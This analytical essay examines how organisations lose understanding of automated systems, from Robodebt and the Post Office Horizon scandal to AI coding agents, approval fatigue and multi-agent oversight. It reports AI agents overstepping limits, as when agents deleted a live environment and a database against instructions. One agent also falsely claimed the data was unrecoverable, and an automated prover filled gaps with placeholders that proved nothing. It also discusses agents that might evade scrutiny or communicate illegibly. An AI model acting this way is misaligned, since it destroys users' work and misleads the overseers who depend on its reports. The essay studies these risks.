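A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit legislation based on fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet left out this advice. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects this finding. She also found that officials misled the Ombudsman during an investigation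 in 2017. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debts.

The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million on top of the refunds. The commission's evidence later made a stronger claim possible, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Did anyone fail to understand?

Fujitsu's engineers understood a good deal about Horizon's faults, but the Post Office understood much less. Senior Post Office witnesses contradicted each other about whether its management reports recorded every keystroke. An internal paper from January 2017 complained of "a lack of PO technical competence", and Fraser thought Fujitsu might not have told even the Post Office everything about remote access. Like the accounting firm AccComp, the Post Office depended on a supplier that understood the system better than it did. A Post Office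 official in 2003 could have sincerely believed that Horizon was reliable.

There is also some evidence that the Post Office mistook bad design for bad subpostmasters. They used to copy figures from the lottery terminal into Horizon by hand, and corrections to those figures came to £22.8 million in 2007. After the Post Office automated the transfer in 2012, they were below £1 million. (They had already fallen to £4.5 million the year before, so automation can't take all the credit.)

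Ignorance explains what officials believed, but not why they refused to check. When a subpostmaster said she hadn't made an entry, they could have requested the audit data without understanding any code, and Fujitsu charged a few hundred pounds for it. Fraser called it "obvious common sense" to request the data before dismissing or prosecuting anyone.

In July 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert it had relied on in prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped prosecuting that autumn, but the people it had already convicted didn't learn of the advice until 2020. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on criticisms of Horizon linked to the Dalmellington fault, but a manager told the staff assigned to it to stand down the same day. That month the board also approved a strategy that described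 the company's IT as "not fit for purpose", while the Post Office's solicitors wrote to the claimants that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in branches.

It seems that the Post Office's weak understanding of Horizon made the early accusations possible and its refusal to investigate kept them going. From 2013, concealment is the better explanation for its conduct. The inquiry's phrase "knew or should have known" covers both lying and incompetence, and the remaining volumes of the inquiry's report may show which applies to whom.

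Robodebt gives much less support to the idea of lost understanding. The calculation was a division that any recipient could have done if the letter had described it. The department's lawyers had put their objection in writing before the launch, and Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of legal basis from coming out. The best argument for ignorance is that averaging had become familiar, and the officials who automated it forgot that enquiries to employers had made it tolerable, much as someone might delete an old rule from a benefit program without knowing why it was there. Some junior staff may well have been in that position.

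If both organisations had been staffed entirely by honest people who knew no more than the real staff did, Robodebt would probably have ended with the 2014 advice, or at the latest with Carney's first ruling. Horizon would still have led to false accusations for a while, because honest people would have believed the figures, but cases like Lepton would have ended them years sooner. Robodebt would have changed very little if its officials had been better informed but no more honest.

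Secrecy affected how long each case lasted. Journalists and welfare recipients worked out Robodebt's income averaging within months of the mass letters, and the scheme ended three years later. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived, but needed nearly 20 years to prove their case.

### Technological due process

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron described the general problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article about government benefits and security lists. The US Constitution requires due process, which broadly means that the government must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something they are entitled to. Agencies follow separate procedures when they make general rules, usually publishing a draft and inviting comments. Citron argued that neither set of procedures covers automated systems.

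Programmers who translate law into code may change the law in the process. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One led the state to deny health coverage to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that weren't in the law. Nobody had published these rules or asked for comments, because they didn't officially count as rules. Hearings are poorly suited to finding such errors because each one examines a single person's facts. The notice of a decision may give no usable reason, the system may have kept no record of how it reached its answer, and the official in charge may trust the computer.

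Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they rely on a computer's output. She also proposed that agencies test their systems, publish the code, and avoid automating decisions that require judgement.

She also wanted courts to count costs differently. American judges decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing that person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert would charge £20,000 to examine a system. That looks absurd when one person in court stands to lose £500, but if the same fault has cost 1,000 people £500 each, £500,000 is at stake, and one examination could settle all their cases. The subpostmaster at Lepton hired a forensic accountant over £76.09. This made no financial sense for him, but it helped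 everybody else a great deal.

Citron's theory fits Robodebt closely. Dividing annual income by 26 in effect created a new legal definition of income that Parliament had never passed. But the department's lawyers would have learned nothing new if the code had been published.

Horizon is a harder case for Citron's proposals, because it already had the audit trail she recommends, and a good one by Fraser's account. Subpostmasters couldn't get access to it, and the Post Office, which could, usually didn't check it. An audit trail protects people only if the person accused can demand to see it, or if a court won't proceed until somebody has looked. Citron would presumably agree, but most of her safeguards depend on the agency wanting to find its own mistakes. American due process also binds governments, and might not cover a state-owned company enforcing a contract.

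Carney got the law right within months of the first mass letters, so neither case is a reason to give up on individual hearings. But Australia had no way to apply a ruling won by one recipient to the others. Holmes recommended publishing the tribunal's significant decisions. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal or to stop using the method on everyone else.

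## AI that writes and runs background systems

Robodebt's calculation was a single division, which recipients could check once they knew about it. Many organisations now give background work to AI systems whose behaviour comes from training, so there may be no simple rule like that to find. Some of these systems only make forecasts, but AI agents use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, such as finding a fault in a program, writing a correction and installing it.

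### How far AI has got

Nobody has a complete list of what AI does in infrastructure. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered utilities to report every use of AI because the extent "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. But "essential" could describe a forecasting tool or a machine that opens and closes switches, and these carry very different risks.

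The shift to AI has gone furthest in software. By April 2026, about 90% of code changes at one company were labelled as AI-written, according to He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in only 17% of changes to the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI, though developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

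In the electricity industry, AI mostly gives advice. Utilities are slowly adopting lower-risk uses such as chatbots, billing and forecasting, according to POWER Magazine. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyze drone data and manage trees and other vegetation, a task FirstEnergy had neglected before the 2003 blackout. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, plans to forecast demand with a Google weather model. Its finance chief said a one-degree error can mean a difference of about 100 megawatts in demand, and buying emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour. The utility also plans to let AI agents carry out some processes on their own, but declined to say which.

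There are fewer examples of AI in direct control. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that factories and electric grids are starting to let AI output act on equipment, and that some operators of battery, solar and wind farms are exploring agents. Lee runs a company that sells security for industrial systems, and gives no figures. The US energy department is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, but these tools would again advise operators rather than control equipment.

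Public accounts of transport and telecoms are vaguer. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* states that transport networks rely on AI to route traffic, and its *AI in Critical Infrastructure* states that they use AI to predict disruptions. It is hard to tell from such statements whether a person approves each change.

Advice can also turn into something close to control without anyone deciding that it should. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, has been running an AI forecasting model alongside its old one so that staff can look into large disagreements between the two. An interviewee told Verdict that the utility will stop using the old model once it is confident in the new one. The AI will still only give advice, but staff will have lost their easiest way to notice when that advice is wrong.

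### What earlier automation didn't have

A benefit program from 1983 may contain a rule that nobody can explain now, though somebody once could. With a learned model, there was never such a person. A traditional weather forecast rests on equations that a meteorologist can check, while Google's model relies on patterns found in past data. Google says physics-based forecasts do well for a day or two and then lose accuracy quickly, which is a good reason to switch. But a forecaster who switches no longer has a written design to consult when a forecast looks odd.

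This doesn't apply to the *code* that AI writes, which is ordinary code that anyone with the skill can read. If people don't understand it, it's because they haven't read it.

Models also change often. During the 28 months that He and colleagues studied, three major new models came out and the company dropped one of its two main coding tools. The company's records didn't show which model a developer had used. People learn from experience where a tool tends to go wrong, and a new model can make that knowledge out of date within months.

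AI also produces work faster than people can review it. A handful of companies supply most of the leading models, and if ten utilities rely on the same supplier, they may all miss the same problem at the same time. Pendleton and colleagues point out that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs power, water and telecommunications.

The biggest change from the earlier cases is the lack of a written design. Speed and concentration aren't really new. Amazon's planner and enactors were already rewriting directory records faster than anyone could follow, and the Post Office depended on Fujitsu alone.

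### Twice as much code

In June 2025 the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each completed per month. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
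| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to other developers at the company in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Most of the increase came gradually, as developers used the tools more. The company paid for as much AI as anyone wanted, so the researchers think a typical firm would gain less.

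The total number of changes more than tripled, because there were also more developers. If the percentages apply to the same period, then for every 100 changes the company used to make, it now made 310. About 99 of those had no human review, up from 11, and about 65 had a reviewer's comment, up from 39. People were examining more code than before, but the total number of changes grew much faster.

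The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it counts against the expectation that AI would fill the code with obvious faults. It is much weaker evidence about latent defects. In September 2026, such a count would have recorded the update that later brought down Microsoft's email as a success. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

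AI also helped least with old code, where lost understanding is likely to be worst. Adopting it raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Other studies disagree about how much human attention AI-written code gets. In *Comprehension Audits*, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but that gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The rate was below 30% for people who run fleets of agents, though only about half of their changes were reviewed even before agents arrived. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code.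 He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval.

Automating code review may also lead to more code to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Contributions from people jumped at first and then fell below those of comparison projects, while contributions from bots became larger and more numerous.

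### What programmers learn from code they didn't write

A reviewer can catch a mistake only if she understands the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still acquire that understanding when AI helps them. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

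The engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic, which ran the study, calls this "17% lower", but it is 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter. The gap was largest on finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted them by how they had worked.

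| How they used the AI | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the result | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

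The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69%, slightly more than the engineers who had no AI. The harm seems to have come from letting the assistant do the thinking. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The groups are also tiny, and the quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it measured what people had just learned, not their skills a year later.

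Contractor and Reyes found the opposite average effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Their participants studied with or without AI, then took a test without AI. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of that. Some of the benefit remained a week later.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares such experiments and helps explain the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, most of the people who gained had asked the AI to explain concepts. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, using AI harmed people's later performance without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Although the average effects differed, largely the same habits went with learning across the studies, so the average may depend mainly on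 how many people have each habit.

Employers influence this habit. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to finish as fast as they could, and a company that sets a target for the number of changes its developers make gives them much the same instruction.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also provides some evidence over a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of relying on AI were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. These contests forbid AI and may simply select people who used it to learn, so the exception can't show that talented programmers are immune.

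### Epistemic debt

Programmers call a shortcut that makes later changes harder "technical debt". *Epistemic debt* applies the idea to knowledge, and means working code that has grown beyond what its makers understand. Other writers call much the same thing comprehension debt or cognitive debt.

Suppose a team can learn 2,000 lines of new code a month. If it writes 2,000 lines by hand, it keeps up, because it learns the code by writing it. If AI lets it add 6,000 lines a month, after a year there are 48,000 lines that nobody on the team has learned. The code may all work, and not understanding it causes problems only when the team has to change it or find out why it failed.

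The benefit offices of 2020 had lost what Naur called the theory of their programs, meaning the programmers' understanding of how the code works and why it was written that way, through decades of retirements. A team that approves AI-written code without reading it may never form that understanding, and can reach the same position in a year even if nobody leaves.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this could spread to whole organisations. Managers see plausible output and conclude that AI has replaced the skill behind it. They hire fewer beginners, so fewer people learn the work, and the loss stays hidden until something breaks. This resembles what happened at AccComp, but it is a theory based on other people's research, with no new data. The most useful evidence Rohde cites is a 2025 trial in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI but believed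 they had been faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about how AI affects developers' speed in 2026. Developers may well still misjudge the effect, since better tools don't obviously make people better at judging their own work.

Nobody seems to have measured epistemic debt directly by testing, over several years, what a team knows about a system it maintains with AI. But the experiments on individual programmers make it plausible, and the decline in human review at He's company shows how it could build up.

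### AI as an explainer

AI can also reduce this kind of debt. It can describe a program that nobody has documented, write tests for it and answer questions about it at any hour. The tools that extract business rules from old code in minutes already do part of this work. Contractor and Reyes's participants learned more with an AI they could question than without one.

Some of the evidence about AI-written code is reassuring too. A paper by He and colleagues cites a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI's help, and had no more trouble than with handwritten code. He and colleagues also found that managers, many of whom had shipped little code before, increased their output by about 86% after adopting AI. Managers who work on the code again may understand their teams' systems better, but nobody tested this.

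AI review also covers far more code than human review ever did. At He's company it reached 84% of changes, including many that no person would have looked at closely. If the AI reviewers are good, the code could be safer than before even though fewer people understand it. Researchers have only begun to evaluate these reviewers, and people don't necessarily learn more about the code when a reviewer finds a fault.

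There is decent evidence that AI can teach a person who asks it to and can produce code others can work with. Evidence that it has restored an organisation's understanding of a running system is much harder to find. AccComp's neglected help function is also a reason to doubt that people will always ask AI to teach them.

### When AI answers the alarm

AI tools now also respond to failures in running systems. They inspect an alert, look for recent changes that could have caused it, form a hypothesis and sometimes install a fix. *Stable, secure, and scalable*, from the consultancy McKinsey, describes the aim as "zero-touch recovery", in which systems repair common failures and people step in only for new ones. Bainbridge described this same arrangement as a problem in 1983.

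Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that the average repair time will fall but the hardest failures will take longer to fix, because engineers used to learn how their systems behave by fixing the routine failures that AI now handles. The lower average could easily hide these longer repairs.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95 routine failures | 30 minutes each | 5 minutes each |
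| 5 hard failures | 4 hours each | 6 hours each |
| Average of all 100 | 41 minutes | 23 minutes |

Average repair time and total downtime both fall by almost half, so managers and customers may see an improvement. But the extra two hours spent on each hard failure could matter more than all the time saved if those failures are the ones that stop a hospital's records or a city's payments. Kalache offers no data for the prediction, and works for a company that has helped build a simulator for practising such failures. The prediction still deserves a proper test, because the same mechanism left pilots out of practice.

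Agents can also cause failures. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that shows customers what they are spending. People who spoke to the newspaper said the agent deleted the environment in which the system ran, in order to rebuild it.

Amazon replied that the user, not the AI, had made the error. The engineer had broader permissions than intended, and the company said that any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage. It added that the event had affected a single service in part of mainland China. Afterwards it required a second person to review access to live systems.

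Amazon is right that the permissions made the failure possible, and tighter ones would have prevented it whatever the agent did. But the agent's behavior also matters. Companies give experienced engineers broad permissions because they trust them not to delete a live system to fix a fault in it. If agents do this more often than engineers, permissions that used to be safe enough no longer are. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this because only Amazon knows how often its engineers and agents make such changes.

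In a smaller incident in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an entrepreneur, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. It also reported that the data could not be restored, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating live databases from those used for development. The false report Lemkin received was fluent and specific, which may have made it harder to doubt than the silence of the alarm system that misled FirstEnergy's operators.

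### Approving what an agent does

The usual safeguard against such failures is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an agent's important actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents, as companies now build and use them, erode the abilities this person needs.

Agents are useful, they argue, because nobody has to specify each step. That also means nobody can list and test every sequence of steps beforehand, so somebody has to judge the steps while the agent works. This is usually the user, who wants the task finished. She must follow the agent's plan, stated reasoning, choice of tools and the results from those tools, all of which arrive faster than she can read.

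Suppose an agent asks an engineer for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 2,000 is harmful. Checking each request properly takes two minutes, which adds up to almost seven hours a day. If she approves everything unread, she will be right 99.95% of the time and will make a mistake about once every two working weeks, and she may not notice it. It would take unusual discipline to keep reading. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue" and cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

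Over time, they argue, the overseer also loses the skill to judge the work, or never acquires it. Her approvals may then make the next version of the agent worse, because developers can use them as a sign of success in training, and a tired overseer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. Training could therefore favour agents whose plans discourage scrutiny, without anyone intending it.

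The early steps are convincing, and He's figures fit them. The typical reviewer at that company commented on about three changes a month both before and after AI arrived, but approved roughly twice as many without comment afterward. The later steps are less certain, because the evidence on fading skills comes largely from other kinds of automation and from short or preliminary studies, and Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possibility.

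They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for which the user is responsible, and that agents are improving too quickly for habits to catch up. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but an overseer whose attention the agent has already exhausted still has to read them. A third is that well-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI and that laws already require oversight.

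Their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", goes too far. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who questioned the AI about its code understood that code at least as well as those who wrote their own. Passive approval seems to be the cause of the harm, and if a company expects 200 approvals a day, almost all of them will be passive.

### Agents that work with other agents

Oversight becomes harder when agents work together. One may write a plan, another carry it out and a third check the result, and each passes on only part of its information. If the first leaves out a warning, the person who reads the final summary never learns about it.

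*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may run all the agents, several organisations may run agents under shared rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. In the first setting, the organisation can at least record every message and shut everything down. In the others, a failure may arise between agents with different owners, and no single owner can see or stop all of it.

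Reid and colleagues list two ways in which people could lose track of the messages between agents. There may be too many to read, and they may drift into a form that people can't follow. Agents built on language models mostly communicate in ordinary words, which makes them easier to supervise, but this could change. If a battery farm's agent and a grid operator's agent negotiate thousands of times a day, and their developers reward speed, a long explanation could shrink to a code that works for the two agents but that people can't read. Reid and colleagues warn that some methods of oversight rely on features of today's models that may not last. This is a risk to prepare for, and they don't report that it has already caused an infrastructure failure.

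Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI can handle the kinds of uncertainty found in its training data but struggles with cascading failures and crises outside that range. During such events, people also have the least time to work out what a group of agents is doing.

Finding the cause of a failure may be harder too. Amazon's enactors followed fixed rules, so engineers could reconstruct the October 2025 failure step by step. An agent may act differently if a prompt changes by a few words, so running the same events again might not reproduce the failure. Good records would at least show what each agent did, but an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities couldn't reconstruct what even a single AI system had read, what it had done and why.

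## Whether anyone needs to understand the whole system

The most serious objection to treating lost understanding as a problem is that perhaps nobody has ever understood the whole of any large system. If so, that understanding hasn't been lost, and much of progress may consist of letting people manage without it. A utility that can't reconstruct what its AI did has a problem, but nobody there could ever have explained everything the utility depends on, from grid balancing to copper refining to billing software.

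### Operations performed without thinking

In *An Introduction to Mathematics*, the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1911) attacked the common advice that people should always think about what they are doing. He wrote that civilisation progresses by increasing "the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them".

Whitehead was discussing Arabic numerals. To multiply 27 by 14, a child works out that 27 times 4 is 108, writes 27 one place to the left to make 270, and adds the two to get 378. She doesn't need to know why moving the number to the left works. Whitehead thought an ancient Greek mathematician would have been astonished to learn that much of Western Europe could divide large numbers. He added that many mathematicians dislike arithmetic and aren't especially good at it.

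Whitehead's less often quoted next sentence compares thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times, with fresh horses, and should save for decisive moments. He assumed that people who are spared routine thought can still think when it matters. But they also need occasional practice. The copilots of flight 447 had been spared manual flying at high altitude for their whole careers, and this did not help them in the emergency.

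The economist Friedrich Hayek quoted Whitehead's line in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he opposed central planning because the knowledge needed to run an economy never exists in one place. Much of it concerns passing circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without having it. The price of tin rises whether a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal. A canning factory then uses less tin, and its managers needn't know why the price rose. Hayek compared such managers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

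Hayek describes very well how a society can work without anyone understanding the whole of it. But the price of tin rises only because somebody knows about the mine and acts on that knowledge. Hayek wrote that the market works because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators were also watching a few dials, but the dials had stopped, and the operators' view didn't overlap enough with anyone else's for them to find out.

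Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only when something changes. A system that nobody understands may therefore run well for decades, as the unemployment benefit programs did until Congress changed the rules.

### Why people don't notice how little they know

People often don't realize how little they know about the systems they use. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked Yale students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets. When the students rated themselves again after writing out step by step how some of the devices worked, their ratings fell.

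Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures, such as how to bake a cake. People notice at once when they can't recall a capital, but they may mistake a mental picture of a toilet's handle and tank for an explanation of how it works.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that people also become less confident after trying to explain something unrelated, which suggests that the attempt teaches them about more than the device they tried to explain. It also mentions the possibility that people confuse access to knowledge, for example through a phone, with having the knowledge themselves.

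Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, tested whether people feel they understand something better when they believe scientists understand it. They ran four online experiments with nearly 700 volunteers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*. The volunteers read short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock or a weather system that rains helium. Nobody got an explanation, but some volunteers read that scientists understood the phenomenon and others read that scientists didn't yet. Those who thought scientists understood it rated their own understanding higher than the others did.

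The effect was small, and Brown University (2016) notes that most volunteers didn't claim to understand the phenomena fully. It also disappeared when the volunteers heard the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. So people seem to respond to whether they could get the knowledge, not just whether it exists. Sloman and Rabb call this the *community of knowledge*.

That feeling is reasonable if people can actually get an explanation, as a driver with a good garage nearby can. But the volunteers never tried to get one, and AccComp's accountants rarely opened the function that would have provided one.

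The same feeling may help hide a loss of understanding inside an organisation. If everyone in a benefits office believes that a colleague knows the old program, nobody will feel less informed when that colleague retires. This is a guess, since the experiments involved strangers and fictional rocks, but it fits how surprised AccComp's managers were.

### Faster wheels and no better understanding

Technology can even improve without anyone understanding it better. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) gave French students a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if they are unevenly placed, so that it already tends to tip forward.

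Each student had five tries and then passed the last two settings and their results to the next student. There were 14 chains of five students. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of the final wheel, in metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average score on the ten predictions | 4.60 | 4.47 |

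The best possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved about 70% of the possible improvement, even though the students' understanding didn't improve.

In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory, which barely helped. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got one that mentioned neither. Those whose inherited theory covered only one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they stopped trying wheels that would have taught them about the other. A maintainer who inherits confident but incomplete documentation may likewise explore less than one who inherits none.

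The result doesn't mean that understanding is useless. Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American in "Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It" that imperfect understanding isn't the same as none. The students avoided obviously bad settings, so they weren't tinkering at random.

The conditions were also ideal for trial and error, because a failed wheel did no harm, the result came within seconds, and the track never changed. If the track were ten times longer, a good start would matter less, and the weights should probably move closer to the axle. A student who knew why the old wheel was fast could work this out, but one who had only inherited its settings would have to start experimenting again. The researchers didn't test this, but the engineers who tried to make Fogbank again without knowing about the impurity it needed were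 in much the same position. They could experiment until they found the reason, whereas an air traffic controller can't try several settings to see which one keeps the aircraft apart.

### Proofs that nobody has digested

Mathematics may be the best case for doing without understanding, because a computer can check that a proof is correct even if no person follows it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, which they reach by forming two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs can grow as more points are added. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

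*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that, on the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the proof and translated it into terms others could use. This had required them to discuss, simplify and improve the argument. Park describes a proof as a product and understanding as a capacity.

Two teams also tried to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. One team's automated system lacked some of the number theory it needed, so it filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. The other team finished, but only by assuming the two deepest results instead of proving them. These gaps are probably temporary, since they came from what people had not yet added to Lean's library. But somebody will still have to read the formal statement to know what the computer has checked.

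Checking that the statement is right takes much less work than following the proof, so the specialisation objection mostly holds here. If a complete Lean proof exists and the statement is right, mathematicians can rely on the theorem before any of them knows why it is true. But Park thinks a field needs people trained to absorb the proof in order to build on its ideas.

Few other systems are as easy to check as a mathematical proof. Unlike a theorem, a benefit program can become wrong overnight when Congress passes a law. No checker can confirm that a 14-day hold on payments is still a good idea, either.

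### What dispersed knowledge depends on

The objection is right that no one person has to understand everything, but that doesn't make it safe for the knowledge to disappear. Somebody still has to understand each part, and in the invented benefits office nobody did after Ruth retired.

It is hard to tell in advance which pieces of knowledge will matter. Park describes researchers who trained a small neural network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, and then worked out its method. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle. The researchers could see this only because they already knew the relevant mathematics, which had been developed for other purposes. Park wants more public money for mathematics and so has an interest in such examples, but the concern about the supply of mathematicians is fair. George Washington University admitted no new funded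 doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half.

The people who each understand part of a system also need to be able to combine their knowledge in time. Before the 2003 blackout and during the certification of the 737 MAX, different groups each had part of the information, but nobody put it together. Hayek would expect knowledge to be dispersed this way, but in his tin market prices coordinate people who each know only part of the situation, and nothing did that in these two cases. Combining knowledge is harder in systems where small faults interact in unexpected ways, because nobody can predict who will need to talk to whom.

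Finally, the experts have to answer to the people the system affects. Fujitsu's engineers held, in one place, the records that could have shown which Horizon shortfalls were false, but this did not help Lee Castleton because the engineers did not have to answer to him.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, asks whether this requirement would still hold if AI never made mistakes. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly but has no authority to decide what the tasks should be. An agency using it might send someone a decision that is clear, consistent and correct under the rules, yet nobody that person can reach could explain why the rule is as it is. Yao accepts that no society can expect everyone to master everything, but argues that a few surviving experts aren't enough. The people affected need a usable way to get reasons and remedies, and the officials,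 doctors and lawyers who stand between them and the system need enough judgement of their own to do more than approve its output.

Yao's argument is about what institutions owe people and includes no measurements, so an agency can't use it to work out how much of this capacity is enough. But it is quite good for distinguishing harmless losses from harmful ones. For example, hardly anyone can calculate with logarithm tables any more, and this loss is harmless by Yao's standard because no one has lost a right of appeal as a result.

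### When institutions stop needing people

So far the question has been whether people know enough to keep a system working and correct it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry more broadly about whether there will still be a reason for the system to serve them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law voluntarily, so even a dictator can't mistreat everyone at once. The researchers think this dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

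The closest example is a state that lives on oil revenue. It depends less on taxing its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, many states could be in that position. About 60% of American GDP currently goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy things mainly because somebody needs their work, and their ability to pay is the main reason companies make what they want.

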